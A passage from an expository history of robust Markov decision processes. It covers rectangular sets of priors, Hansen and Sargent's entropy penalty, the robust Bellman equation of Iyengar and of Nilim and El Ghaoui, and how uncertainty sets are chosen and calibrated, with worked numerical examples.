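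Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. If the person first learns whether the ball is red, the original set for the urn is already rectangular, because every distribution in it gives red a probability of 1/3 and the split between blue and green matters only at the second stage.

In other problems the natural description is already rectangular. One of Epstein and Schneider's examples is a random walk that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The person knows only that the chance of moving up lies in some interval. If the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 at every step, any sequence of chances within it is possible. A bet that pays 1 if the first two steps cancel out then has a worst-case value of 0.4, because after either first step the adversary can set the chance of a reversal to 0.4. If the chance were unknown but the same at both steps, the worst-case value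 would be 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The rectangular set is therefore suitable when the chance may change between steps, but too pessimistic when it cannot.

### Hansen and Sargent's penalty

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a different approach, adapted from robust control. Giordani and Söderlind (2004) name Ellsberg's paradox as a motivation for their work as well as for Epstein's. Their decision maker has one approximating model p and worries that the truth is some nearby model q. Relative entropy measures the gap:

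D(q‖p) = Σ q(s) log[ q(s)/p(s) ].

It is zero when the models agree and large when data would soon tell them apart. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, studied two ways to limit the adversary. One caps the total discounted entropy of q. The other allows any q but adds θD(q‖p) to the decision maker's payoff, so the adversary chooses a distant model only if it does enough damage to justify the cost. For a single step with next-state values V(s), the penalised minimum is

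min over q of { E_q[V] + θ D(q‖p) } = −θ log E_p[ exp(−V/θ) ].

The worst q is proportional to p(s) exp(−V(s)/θ), so it shifts probability toward states with low values. A small θ makes the decision maker very cautious, and a very large θ gives nearly the ordinary expected value. The formula also describes a person who trusts p completely but is more averse to risk.

The penalty allows a step-by-step calculation because relative entropy obeys a chain rule. The relative entropy of a two-stage distribution q is the relative entropy of its first-stage marginal plus the average, under q, of the relative entropies of its conditionals. The penalty therefore splits into one term for each stage.

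Suppose p gives each color in Ellsberg's urn a chance of 1/3 and θ is 1. "Red or green" is then worth 0.380 after "not green" and 1 after "green". The one-step formula combines these values into 0.547 at the start, the same as a direct calculation. "Blue or green" has the same values because p treats red and blue alike. With this single approximating model, the penalty avoids the reversal but does not reproduce Ellsberg's choices.

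### The dispute over enlarging the set

A cap on total entropy defines a set of priors of the kind Gilboa and Schmeidler used, but the set is not rectangular. Hansen and colleagues kept the problem recursive by treating the remaining entropy budget as an additional state variable, which limits what the adversary can do later.

Epstein and Schneider objected that the entropy cap makes choices depend on events that did not happen. In their example, a saver has the same wealth and faces the same future prices in two situations, but chooses differently in each. The situations differ only in the prices that would have applied if another event had occurred. The method guarantees only that the person will carry out the plan that was optimal at the start, and Epstein and Schneider noted that an ordinary Bayesian who believed the worst-case model would choose the same plan. Their objection does not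 apply if θ is fixed instead, because the recursion then depends only on what can still happen.

Hansen and colleagues replied that making a set rectangular enlarges it and so weakens the beliefs it expresses, and that for entropy sets "this enlargement is immense". *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) gives a two-period example. Suppose relative entropy is capped at 0.05 and some news has a probability of 0.025 under the approximating model. The capped set includes models that give this news a probability of, for example, 0.001. What happens after the news then counts toward the cap with a weight of only 0.001, so its relative entropy can be as high as 29, while 0.69 is enough to turn a fair coin into one that always lands heads.

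The enlarged set can combine this extreme conditional with the ordinary probability of 0.025. As the probability of the news in the first model shrinks to zero, the limit on the conditional disappears. This happens for any news whose probability under the approximating model is below 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%. If every piece of news is that unlikely, the cap restricts none of the conditionals.

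Hansen and Sargent also argue that enlargement can lead to inadmissible decisions, meaning that some other decision is at least as good under every model the person considers possible and better under at least one. In the urn example, a bet on red is worth 1/5 under the enlarged set, so the person prefers a sure payment worth 1/4, even though red wins with probability 1/3 under every distribution in the original set. They cite the statistician Irving Good's 1952 test, which accepts a minimax solution only if its worst-case prior is reasonable. An urn with 50 red balls fails this test.

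Epstein and Schneider defended enlarging the set by distinguishing the models a person considers possible from the set of priors that represents the person's preferences, which also reflects reasoning backwards from the future. On this reading, enlarging the set does not imply that the person thinks the urn might hold 50 red balls. Enlargement rules out an intuitive choice in the urn example, but they knew of no such choice for entropy sets, though they admitted that they could not prove there was none. They also suggested limiting the entropy of each one-step distribution separately, which gives a rectangular set without any enlargement.

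Their distinction explains why the enlarged set may contain models that the person knows to be false, but it does not improve the resulting choices, because the person still turns down a known chance of 1/3 for a sure 1/4. Hansen and Sargent's criticism is therefore convincing for limits that apply to the whole future at once and for a single unknown that affects several stages, but not for limits set separately for each step. Their own 2022 model combines a rectangular set, for models whose parameters may change over time, with an entropy penalty, for the possibility that all of those models are wrong.

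### Rectangularity reaches operations research

Iyengar brought rectangularity into dynamic programming in the report on robust MDPs that criticised Satia and Lave and their successors for overlooking it. He took the term from a 2001 working-paper version of Epstein and Schneider's article and credited them with the structure of his model. He also cited Gilboa and Schmeidler, and Hansen and Sargent, among his theoretical sources. Iyengar replaced the economists' set of priors over event histories with a set of next-state distributions for each state-action pair, and noted that the economists had not explained how to choose their set or how to solve the resulting problem efficiently.

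Iyengar also reused the two-stage urn to warn about rectangularity. A rectangular set treats the second stage as if an independent copy of the urn determined it, and Iyengar called the implied prior "very counterintuitive". He still considered the assumption often appropriate over a finite horizon, because the unknowns in different periods typically have separate sources.

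## Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2002 to 2005: the robust Bellman equation

The worst-case recursion predates the report that Garud Iyengar of Columbia University submitted in December 2002. Satia had written it down for finitely many states in a 1968 thesis, and Bagnell and colleagues had used it in 2001. But according to Iyengar, the thesis did not explicitly prove that the recursion's solution is the max-min value, and Nilim and El Ghaoui noted that Bagnell and colleagues gave their recursion without proof.

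Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, at the University of California, Berkeley, had meanwhile reached the same recursion in a 2002 report on routing aircraft. Iyengar found their report while preparing his own paper for publication. He credited it with efficient algorithms and the idea of building uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions. He also objected that it assumed convex sets, did not show that any policy achieves the recursion's value, and did not discuss how the adversary's choices at different steps relate to each other. Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2003 conference paper dropped the convexity assumption and referred readers to a longer report for the proofs. Iyengar's paper and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* both appeared in journals in 2005.

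Iyengar wanted to know which results of ordinary dynamic programming still hold when the kernel is uncertain, and what assumption they need. Nilim and El Ghaoui set up a game between a controller and nature. They wanted to show that it does not matter who moves first, and that planning for the worst case takes hardly more computation than ordinary planning.

### Sa-rectangular sets

Let U(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the planner holds possible for the state-action pair (s, a). An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it contains every kernel that can be built by taking one distribution from each of these sets:

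U = { P : P(· | s, a) is in U(s, a) for every s and a }.

U is the product of the sets U(s, a). Each U(s, a) commonly consists of all distributions within some distance of the one estimated for that pair.

Suppose the machine's owner is unsure about both actions and thinks the breakdown chance is between 0 and 0.4 for *run* and between 0 and 0.1 for *maintain*. If every combination of the two chances is possible, the set of possible pairs is a rectangle, so it is sa-rectangular. If the owner knew that maintenance always cuts the breakdown chance to a quarter of its value under *run*, only the pairs on the rectangle's diagonal would be possible, and the set would not be sa-rectangular.

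Iyengar's rectangularity assumption also applies across time. Each time the process returns to state s and the planner takes action a, the adversary can pick a different distribution from U(s, a), regardless of its earlier choices.

### The recursion for a finite horizon

Suppose the planner makes N decisions and then receives a final reward g(s) that depends on the last state. Set V_N = g and work backwards:

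V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_{t+1}(s′) ].

If the reward also depends on the next state, it goes inside the minimum, because the adversary then influences it. Iyengar proved that V_0(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can guarantee from s, including policies that randomise or use the whole history.

The proof uses the argument behind Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets. Today's choice of distribution does not restrict later ones, so the adversary can minimise the return from every possible next state at once and then choose today's distribution given those minima. A policy's worst-case return therefore equals today's reward plus the lowest expected value of tomorrow's worst-case return.

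The planner can also choose freely how to continue after each history, and does best by choosing the continuation with the highest guarantee, which gives the recursion. The final reward depends only on the last state, so V_{N−1} depends only on the state at time N − 1. The same argument applies at each earlier time, so the planner can ignore the history before the current state.

Randomising does not help either, because the adversary can choose a separate worst distribution for each action. The guarantee for a randomised choice is therefore a weighted average of the guarantees for the individual actions, which is never higher than the best of them.

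### The infinite horizon

With discounting and no final date, the same reasoning leads to the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

As in the ordinary Bellman equation, V appears on both sides. Let L be the operator that puts a guess x into the right-hand side and returns the new guess Lx. The proof that the equation has exactly one solution, the max-min value, has four steps. It assumes that each minimum is attained, which is true when there are finitely many states and each U(s, a) is closed. Iyengar's version avoids this assumption by using distributions that come within a small ε of the infimum.

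**L is monotone.** If x is at most y in every state, then the expected value of x is at most that of y under every distribution. The minimum over distributions and the maximum over actions preserve this order, so Lx is at most Ly in every state.

**L is a contraction.** Suppose x and y differ by at most d in any state. For a given state-action pair, let q be the worst distribution for y. The expected value of x under q is at most d above the minimum for y, and the minimum for x is no higher than that expected value. Swapping x and y gives the opposite bound, so the two minima differ by at most d. Discounting reduces this bound to γd, and choosing the best action cannot increase it. So L shrinks distances by the factor γ and has exactly one fixed point V.

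**Some policy guarantees V.** Let π be the policy that takes a maximising action in every state. By the robust Bellman equation, every p in U(s, π(s)) satisfies

r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ≥ V(s).

So following π for one period and then receiving V at the next state is worth at least V(s), whatever distribution the adversary picks. Applying the same inequality at each later state extends this to any number of periods. As that number grows, discounting shrinks the final V term to zero, so the value of π from s is at least V(s) under every kernel in U.

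**No policy guarantees more.** For each pair (s, a), take the distribution in U(s, a) under which the expected value of V is lowest, and put all these distributions into one table P\*. Because U is a product, P\* belongs to U. Under P\*, the robust Bellman equation turns into the ordinary Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P\*(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

V is therefore the optimal value of an ordinary MDP with kernel P\*, so no policy of any kind can achieve more than V(s) under P\*. Since P\* is one of the kernels the adversary may choose, no policy can guarantee more than V(s).

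Only the last step needs the product structure. Grand-Clément points out that the contraction also holds for uncertainty sets that are not products. The recursion then still converges, but the result can be below the true worst case, as the 4/9 for the bet on Ellsberg's urn was, because the recursion takes the worst case for each state-action pair separately.

Nilim and El Ghaoui's recursion likewise uses only the set of possible values for each row of a transition matrix, so their theorem is exact only when every combination of those row values is allowed.

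### The machine under the robust equation

For the machine with breakdown chances of 0 to 0.4 for *run* and 0 to 0.1 for *maintain*, the worst chances are the upper limits. Always running still guarantees 20.6. The formula from the first section gives the guarantee for always maintaining, which is lower than before:

(6 − 18 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.09 × 0.1) = 4.2/0.109 = 38.5

The owner should maintain the machine. A Broken machine is then worth −20 + 0.9 × 38.5 = 14.7.

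To check that these values solve the robust Bellman equation, put them into the right-hand side for a Working machine. If the breakdown chance is q, the expected value of the next state is 38.5 − 23.9q, which is lowest at the highest possible q. The scores of the two actions are

run: 10 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 38.5 + 0.4 × 14.7) = 36.1

maintain: 6 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 38.5 + 0.1 × 14.7) = 38.5

The higher score is 38.5, which matches the value we started with, and the equation for the Broken state holds by construction. The score of 36.1 for *run* is well above 20.6 because that score is for running one period and maintaining from then on.

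Only the upper limits affect the solution, not the lower limits of 0. With an upper limit of 0.1 for *maintain*, the owner would switch to *run* only if the upper limit for *run* were below about 0.286.

### Why the order of play does not matter

In the max-min problem the planner commits to a policy and the adversary responds. In the min-max problem the adversary commits to a kernel first, and the planner responds with the best policy for it. Moving second never hurts, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value. In many games it is strictly lower. For example, in the coin-matching game from the earlier section on Shapley, a player who must show a coin first, without randomising, always loses.

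For sa-rectangular sets the two values are equal, a property that Nilim and El Ghaoui call perfect duality. The proof above already contains the reason. The planner can guarantee V(s) when moving first. If the adversary moves first and commits to P\*, the planner cannot get more than V(s). So

V(s) ≤ max over π of min over P of R(π, P) ≤ min over P of max over π of R(π, P) ≤ V(s),

and all of these numbers are the same. In the machine example, an adversary who has to commit first chooses breakdown chances of 0.4 and 0.1, and the owner's best reply is to maintain, for 38.5. Nilim and El Ghaoui also considered a game in which the two sides take turns, with one decision rule and one set of transition matrices at each stage, and showed that it has the same value again.

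Duality holds because the adversary can choose a worst distribution for each action separately, and so gains nothing from knowing which action the planner will take. It does not follow from the standard minimax theorems, which need a return that is concave in the policy and convex in the kernel, or a somewhat weaker version of these conditions. Grand-Clément notes that the discounted return is neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel. The sets U(s, a) do not have to be convex, so the result covers a planner who has, for instance, three candidate distributions for each pair and no reason to consider mixtures of them.

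P\* is not the worst kernel for every policy, however. Suppose that the first move leads to state A or state B, as the adversary prefers. In A the planner can work, which earns 10, or rest, which earns nothing, and B always pays 5. Against the best policy, which works in A, the adversary sends the process to B. Against a policy that rests in A, the adversary would do better to send it there. P\* is the worst kernel for the best policy only, and a planner who wants to know the guarantee of some other policy has to compute it separately. The equation for that is the robust Bellman equation without the maximum:

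Vπ(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · min over p in U(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′) Vπ(s′).

### Kernels that stay fixed and kernels that change

Iyengar distinguishes a static adversary, which chooses one kernel and keeps it, from a dynamic adversary, which can change the kernel at each step. The dynamic adversary has more options, so it can be too pessimistic a model of a fixed kernel, as with the random walk in the previous section.

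Iyengar compared two kinds of network to show when each assumption fits. In a road network, traffic may well have changed by the time a vehicle returns to the same junction. A data network runs much faster, so a delay that is high now is likely to still be high when the next packet arrives, which makes a dynamic adversary less appropriate.

In the discounted problem with an infinite horizon, the choice between a static and a dynamic adversary does not affect the value. The proof that π guarantees V(s) used only the fact that the distribution at each step lies in U(s, a), so it also covers an adversary who changes the distribution at every visit. The proof that no policy guarantees more used P\*, which never changes, so a static adversary can already hold the planner to V(s). Nilim and El Ghaoui state that all four combinations of stationary and time-varying behavior by the planner and the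 adversary have the same value. Iyengar also proved that the two adversaries give the same value for every stationary policy, optimal or not.

Against a static adversary, learning cannot raise the max-min value above V(s), because no policy earns more than V(s) against the fixed kernel P\*. Iyengar's report is therefore wrong to say that a stationary policy is not optimal in this case and that the best response is a "universal policy", which adapts to what it observes. Learning can raise the return only if the true kernel is more favorable than P\*. If the machine's true breakdown chance under *run* is 0.1, always running is worth 75.2, but an owner who always maintains will never find that out. Running the machine for one period to gather evidence would lower the guarantee from 38.5 to 36.1, so the max-min objective rules it out.

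With a finite horizon, static and dynamic adversaries can produce different worst cases. Suppose a process starts at a junction and runs for four periods. From the junction, the adversary sends it down a short or a long branch, and the planner has no decisions to make. The short branch lasts one period, gives a reward of 2, and returns to the junction. The long branch lasts two periods, gives a reward of 5 in the second, and then returns. A static adversary must pick the same branch on every visit, so the total reward is 4 with the short branch or 5 with the long one, and the worst case is 4. A dynamic adversary can pick the short branch on the first visit and the long branch on the second, in period three. The process then ends before the reward of 5 arrives, so the total is 2.

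The dynamic adversary benefits from the deadline here, and discounting makes a distant deadline unimportant. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the difference between the two finite-horizon values shrinks geometrically, at rate γ per period, as the horizon N grows. An explicit bound is easy to derive. Let M be the gap between the highest and the lowest reward available in any one period, and subtract the lowest reward from all of them. This changes both values by the same amount and puts every reward between 0 and M. The rewards after period N are then worth at least 0 and at most

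γᴺM/(1 − γ).

Cutting the problem off after N periods thus lowers the max-min value by at most this amount, for either adversary. The infinite-horizon value is the same for both adversaries, so their N-period values also differ by at most this amount. For the machine, M is 30 and the bound is 300 × 0.9ᴺ, or about 1.5 for 50 periods and 0.008 for 100. The machine's two N-period values are in fact equal, because the highest breakdown chance is a worst choice in every period.

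The result helped Nilim and El Ghaoui use sets estimated from data in a game they could solve. A confidence region is much easier to estimate when the kernel does not change, but the finite-horizon game with a fixed kernel seemed hard to solve. They therefore built the sets U(s, a) as if the kernel were fixed and solved the game with a changing kernel, which dynamic programming can handle. With rewards instead of costs, the solution is a lower bound on what the policy guarantees against a fixed kernel, and the bound is close when the horizon is long and rewards are discounted.

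### A game with alternating moves

The robust MDP can also be turned into a stochastic game in which only one player moves at a time. The positions of the game are the states s and the state-action pairs (s, a). The planner picks an action a in position s and collects r(s, a), and play moves to (s, a). The adversary then picks a distribution p from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from p. Each period of the MDP takes two moves, so each move is discounted by √γ, about 0.949 for γ = 0.9.

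Only one player moves at each position, so Shapley's val operation becomes a maximum at the planner's positions and a minimum at the adversary's. Combining the two moves gives the robust Bellman equation.

Grand-Clément points out two differences between this game and the original problem. The adversary in the game can randomise over distributions, and both players can see and react to the distributions it chose in the past. In a robust MDP, the planner sees only states and actions. For discounted games with closed and bounded sets of choices, neither difference matters, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position and don't randomise. The main theorems for sa-rectangular sets are in that sense close to corollaries of game theory, although researchers on robust MDPs proved them directly.

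The connection to game theory is more useful where the direct proofs fail. If the planner maximises the long-run average reward, there is no discount factor, so the contraction argument no longer works. Game theorists have studied average payoffs since the late 1950s, and Grand-Clément concludes from their results on games with alternating moves that a stationary deterministic policy is still optimal for the average reward if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and finite.

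### Robust value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any guess and applies L repeatedly. After t sweeps the error is at most γᵗ times the initial error, as in an ordinary MDP. In the machine example, starting from zero, the first sweep gives the same values as it does under the nominal model. In the second sweep, *maintain* has a value of 12.3 and *run* 8.2, and *maintain* stays ahead in every later sweep. After 50 sweeps both values are within 0.17 of the exact ones.

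The number of sweeps is therefore about the same as for an ordinary MDP. Iyengar tested this on random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, stopping when a sweep changed the values by less than a millionth. Ordinary value iteration took about 154 sweeps on average, and the robust version took between 151 and 153, depending on the size of the uncertainty sets. The robust version does more work only within each sweep, because it has to solve the inner problem for every state-action pair.

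The inner problem can be solved approximately. If each inner minimum is accurate to within δ, each sweep adds an error of at most γδ. Later sweeps shrink that error by a factor of γ each time, so the total never exceeds γδ/(1 − γ). To keep the overall error within a tolerance ε, Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithm sets δ = (1 − γ)ε/(2γ), which limits the error from the inner problems to ε/2. It stops when a sweep changes every value by less than δ, which limits the error from stopping early to another ε/2. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the inner minima must be accurate to about 0.006.

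Satia and Lave used robust policy iteration. On the machine with its new limits, starting from *run*, it again switches to *maintain* after one round and then stops. With finitely many states and actions, it always stops as long as it keeps the old action whenever that action is still among the best. Each round also multiplies the distance to the optimal values by at most γ. In Iyengar's tests it needed about three rounds.

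The hard part is finding the worst-case value of a policy. Satia and Lave started from a permitted distribution for each state, computed the policy's values under those distributions, found the worst distribution in each state for those values, and repeated until nothing changed. This procedure converges because it is ordinary policy iteration for the MDP that the adversary faces when the planner's policy is fixed, though Iyengar objected that Satia and Lave had not proved convergence. Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the distance to the worst-case values by at most γ, even when the sets of permitted distributions are not convex.

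Iyengar's own alternative is an optimisation problem. Among all vectors V that satisfy

V(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) for every state s and every p in U(s, π(s)),

the worst-case value of π is the one with the largest sum. Each constraint is linear in V, so the permitted vectors form a convex set. There may be infinitely many constraints, however, and Iyengar expected most users to replace the exact calculation with a few sweeps of value iteration.

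Ordinary MDPs can also be solved with a single linear program, which finds the smallest V that is at least as high as the score of every action in every state. This method does not carry over directly to robust MDPs, because V(s) must then be at least as high as a minimum of linear functions, and the vectors that satisfy such a condition do not generally form a convex set. When each U(s, a) is a polytope, Grand-Clément obtains a linear program with a separate copy of the value vector for every deterministic stationary policy. The mail-order company's problem, with 64 states and two actions, would need 2⁶⁴ copies.

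## Choosing the uncertainty set and solving the inner problem, 2003 to 2005

A robust sweep takes more computation than an ordinary one because of the inner problem, which is to find the distribution p in U(s, a) with the lowest expected value Σ p(s′) v(s′), given the current values v(s′) of the next states. With S states, the ordinary weighted average takes about S multiplications. The choice of U(s, a) determines how much more work the robust sweep needs and how well the set reflects what the data can rule out. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, credit Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, with the first efficient methods for this step.

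### Lists, intervals and ellipsoids

The simplest set is a list of K candidate distributions for each state-action pair. Solving the inner problem then requires computing K weighted averages, so robust planning takes about K times as much computation as ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui recommended lists when K is moderate. A list suits a planner who has a few rival models, such as forecasts from three weather services. However, because the uncertainty set is a product over state-action pairs, the adversary may use one service's forecast in one state and another's in the next.

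The sorting method of Givan and colleagues is enough to solve the inner problem for interval uncertainty sets, but Nilim and El Ghaoui argued against these sets because they can represent statistical error very poorly.

An ellipsoid limits the squared deviations from the estimate p₀ jointly. Iyengar studied the version

Σ (p(s′) − p₀(s′))² / p₀(s′) ≤ t,

whose left side is the chi-square distance. As long as no probability hits zero, the lowest expected value is

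E[v] − √(t · Var[v]),

with the mean and variance taken under p₀. The adversary lowers the mean by √t standard deviations.

This formula fails when it makes a probability negative. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so for t = 0.25 the formula gives −5, which is lower than any possible outcome, because it assigns the better state a probability of −0.05. Iyengar wrote that Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithm worked only if the requirement that probabilities be non-negative was dropped. His own method keeps the requirement. It replaces every value above some level α with α, applies the formula to the capped values, and chooses the α that gives the highest result. In the example, the best α is 0 and the answer is 0. Finding α takes one sort of the states and one pass through them, which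 is on the order of S log S steps.

The square root is an obstacle only to computing exact answers. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) proved that, when the uncertainty sets are Euclidean balls, deciding whether a policy's worst-case value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for that comparison, which has been an open problem since 1976.

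### Total-variation balls

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It equals half the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Iyengar knew of no earlier analysis of uncertainty sets based on this distance for robust dynamic programming.

With a radius of δ, the adversary takes up to δ of probability from the best next states, starting with the highest value, and gives all of it to the worst one. Moving a unit of probability lowers the mean by the difference in value between its old and new states, so no other move lowers the mean more. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that only the worst state receives probability when the set weights errors in all states equally. With unequal weights, several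 states may receive it.

In the machine example, a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary raise the breakdown probability of *run* from 0.2 to 0.4. In the earlier three-state example, states C, B and A have values 20, 60 and 100 and estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The adversary moves probability 0.2 from A to C, which lowers the expected value from 72 to 56.

Iyengar's method takes one sort, or S log S steps. If rewards do not depend on the next state, all state-action pairs can share one sorted list, as with intervals, and each inner problem then takes at most one pass through the list.

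A total-variation ball ignores which transitions are possible. If the model had a state in which the machine has burned down, a radius of 0.2 would allow a 20% chance of fire after every action. Asadi and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting each ball to a list of possible next states. Total variation also ignores how similar two states are, whereas the Wasserstein balls used in later work take this into account.

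### The worst distribution in a relative-entropy ball

A relative-entropy ball contains every distribution p with D(p‖p₀) ≤ β. Here D is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that Hansen and Sargent used as a penalty. The ball instead sets a hard limit on each step, and the lowest expected value in it is

max over λ > 0 of [ −λ log( Σ p₀(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ) ) − λβ ].

Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui obtained this through Lagrangian duality. A direct proof needs only one identity. For any λ > 0, let Z be the sum inside the logarithm and define the tilted distribution

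q(s′) = p₀(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ) / Z,

which is the worst distribution under Hansen and Sargent's penalty with θ = λ. The logarithm of q(s′) is log p₀(s′) − v(s′)/λ − log Z. Putting this into the definition of D(p‖q), multiplying by λ and rearranging gives, for every distribution p,

Σ p(s′) v(s′) = −λ log Z − λ D(p‖p₀) + λ D(p‖q).

If p is in the ball, D(p‖p₀) is at most β. The last term is never negative, because relative entropy never is. So

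Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≥ −λ log Z − λβ.

Call the right-hand side g(λ). Every λ gives a lower bound on the expected value of every distribution in the ball.

The bound is exact when λ is chosen so that D(q‖p₀) = β. Then q is in the ball, and setting p = q in the identity shows that the expected value under q equals g(λ). So q is the worst distribution in the ball, and no other λ can give a higher bound.

Such a λ exists if β is below −log κ, where κ is the probability under p₀ of the states with the lowest value. When λ is very large, q is almost the same as p₀ and the divergence is near 0. As λ falls toward 0, q concentrates on the lowest-value states and the divergence rises continuously to −log κ, so it equals β at some point. If β is larger than −log κ, the adversary can put all the probability on those states, and g(λ) approaches their value as λ goes to 0.

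For the machine's *run* action, moving the breakdown chance from 0.2 to 0.4 costs

0.4 log(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) = 0.105,

so a ball with that radius allows breakdown chances of up to 0.4. Under the policy of always running, the worst-case values are 20.6 for Working and −1.5 for Broken. The best λ is 22.5, for which −λ log Z is 14.118 and λβ is 2.354, leaving 11.76. The direct calculation, 0.6 × 20.59 − 0.4 × 1.47, gives the same figure. Then 10 + 0.9 × 11.76 = 20.6, as the robust equation requires.

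### A search over one number

The formula replaces a problem with S unknown probabilities by a search over a single number, λ. For each λ, g(λ) is the minimum over all p of Σ p(s′) v(s′) + λ(D(p‖p₀) − β). The function g is concave because it is a minimum of straight lines in λ, and its slope is D(q‖p₀) − β, where q is the tilted distribution that attains the minimum. So λ is too small when q lies outside the ball and too large when q lies strictly inside it.

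The search also has a known starting range, because the best λ is at most the gap between the highest and lowest next-state values, divided by β. Any larger λ gives a bound below the lowest value, which is useless.

For the machine, the search range for λ is 0 to 211. The search first tries the midpoint, 105, where the tilted breakdown chance is 0.24 and the divergence is 0.004. This is below the limit of 0.105, so the search drops the upper half of the range and tries 53, where the breakdown chance is 0.28, and then 26, where it is 0.37. At 13, the chance is 0.57 and the divergence is 0.33, which is above the limit. The best λ therefore lies between 13 and 26, and each further trial halves the interval.

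Each trial takes one pass through the next states and halves the error in the value. For the machine, 15 halvings reach the accuracy of 0.006 from the earlier example. Stopping early is safe because every g(λ) is a lower bound, so the search can make the planner slightly too cautious but never too optimistic.

Nilim and El Ghaoui estimate that solving one inner problem takes about S log(v_max/δ) operations, where v_max is a bound on the values and δ is the accuracy. For a final tolerance of ε, this multiplies the work of ordinary dynamic programming by a factor of log(1/ε) for the discounted problem and log(N/ε) for N periods. The factor depends very little on the number of states. According to Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's 2020 paper, the worst-case running time of a general-purpose linear programming solver grows with roughly the fourth power of S. Nilim and El Ghaoui's claim that robustness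 comes at "practically no extra computing cost" is therefore fair as a statement about growth, although 15 passes instead of one is a noticeable constant factor.

### Likelihood regions

Nilim and El Ghaoui's preferred description of statistical error was a likelihood region. Let f(s′) be the observed frequency of each next state in n recorded transitions. The region contains every p under which the record is not too improbable, meaning that Σ f(s′) log p(s′) is above some threshold. This is the same as

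D(f‖p) ≤ β,

with the estimate now in the first position and the unknown distribution in the second.

The worst distribution has the form p(s′) = c f(s′)/(v(s′) − μ), where μ is a number below the lowest value and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Moving μ closer to the lowest value shifts more probability to the state with that value. Searching over μ solves the problem with about as much computation as searching over λ.

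The order of the two distributions matters when some transition never occurs in the record. If the machine ran for 20 periods without a breakdown, f gives breakdowns a probability of 0. Every distribution in a relative-entropy ball around f does the same, whatever the radius, because D(p‖f) is infinite for any p that allows a breakdown. A likelihood region with a radius of 0.096, the standard 95% value for 20 observations, allows a breakdown probability of up to 0.09. Relative-entropy balls therefore need a reference distribution that gives every possible transition a positive probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui's variant for planners with prior information is one way to get it, in effect by adding imaginary observations to the record. One imaginary breakdown and one imaginary period without one would raise the estimate from 0 to 1/22.

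When all transitions appear in the data, the shape of the uncertainty set can matter less than its size. In the comparison below, each set is just large enough to include a breakdown probability of 0.4 for the machine. The same radius is then used in the three-state example, whose estimated expected value is 72.

| Set | Radius | Worst probabilities of C, B and A | Expected value | Cost of one inner problem |
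|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 | 56.0 | One sort and one pass |
| Chi-square | 0.25 | 0.366, 0.358, 0.276 | 56.4 | One sort and one pass |
| Relative entropy | 0.105 | 0.374, 0.321, 0.305 | 57.2 | One pass per halving |
| Likelihood | 0.0915 | 0.381, 0.292, 0.327 | 57.8 | One pass per halving |

### Setting the radius from data

Likelihood regions have a standard calibration. When n is large, 2n times the divergence between the observed frequencies and the true distribution, taken in either order, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, one for each probability that can vary freely. To cover the true distribution with 95% confidence, the planner sets β to the 95% quantile of this chi-square distribution divided by 2n. Nilim and El Ghaoui also mention choosing β by resampling the data.

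The machine has two next states, so there is one degree of freedom and the quantile is 3.84. With 100 recorded periods of running and 20 breakdowns, β is 0.019, and the relative-entropy ball allows breakdown chances from 0.126 to 0.282. At 0.282, always running is worth 39.3, so an owner who has no uncertainty about the effects of *maintain* would maintain the machine. If the recorded breakdown rate stayed at 20%, the upper limit would fall below the break-even point of 0.229 after about 780 periods. The radius of 0.105 corresponds to only about 18 periods.

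Iyengar presented the other two sets as approximations to the relative-entropy ball. The chi-square ball of the same radius lies inside that ball and so makes the planner less cautious, although Iyengar called the approximation conservative. For β = 0.105, the chi-square ball allows breakdown probabilities only up to 0.33. At a nominal 95% level, it would contain the true distribution about 83% of the time with two next states, but only about 0.1% of the time with 101. Doubling the radius largely fixes this when the radius is small.

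The L1 ball of radius √(2β) contains the entropy ball, so it has at least the same coverage. Iyengar's formula has an extra factor of ln 2 under the root, which is correct only if the divergence uses base-2 logarithms, but the chi-square calibration uses natural logarithms.

### What the guarantee covers

Petrik and Russell (2019) explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that if the uncertainty set is a 95% confidence region for the whole kernel, the planner can be at least 95% confident that the robust value is a lower bound on the true return. Even a low bound is useful, because it can lead the planner to collect more data or keep the existing policy.

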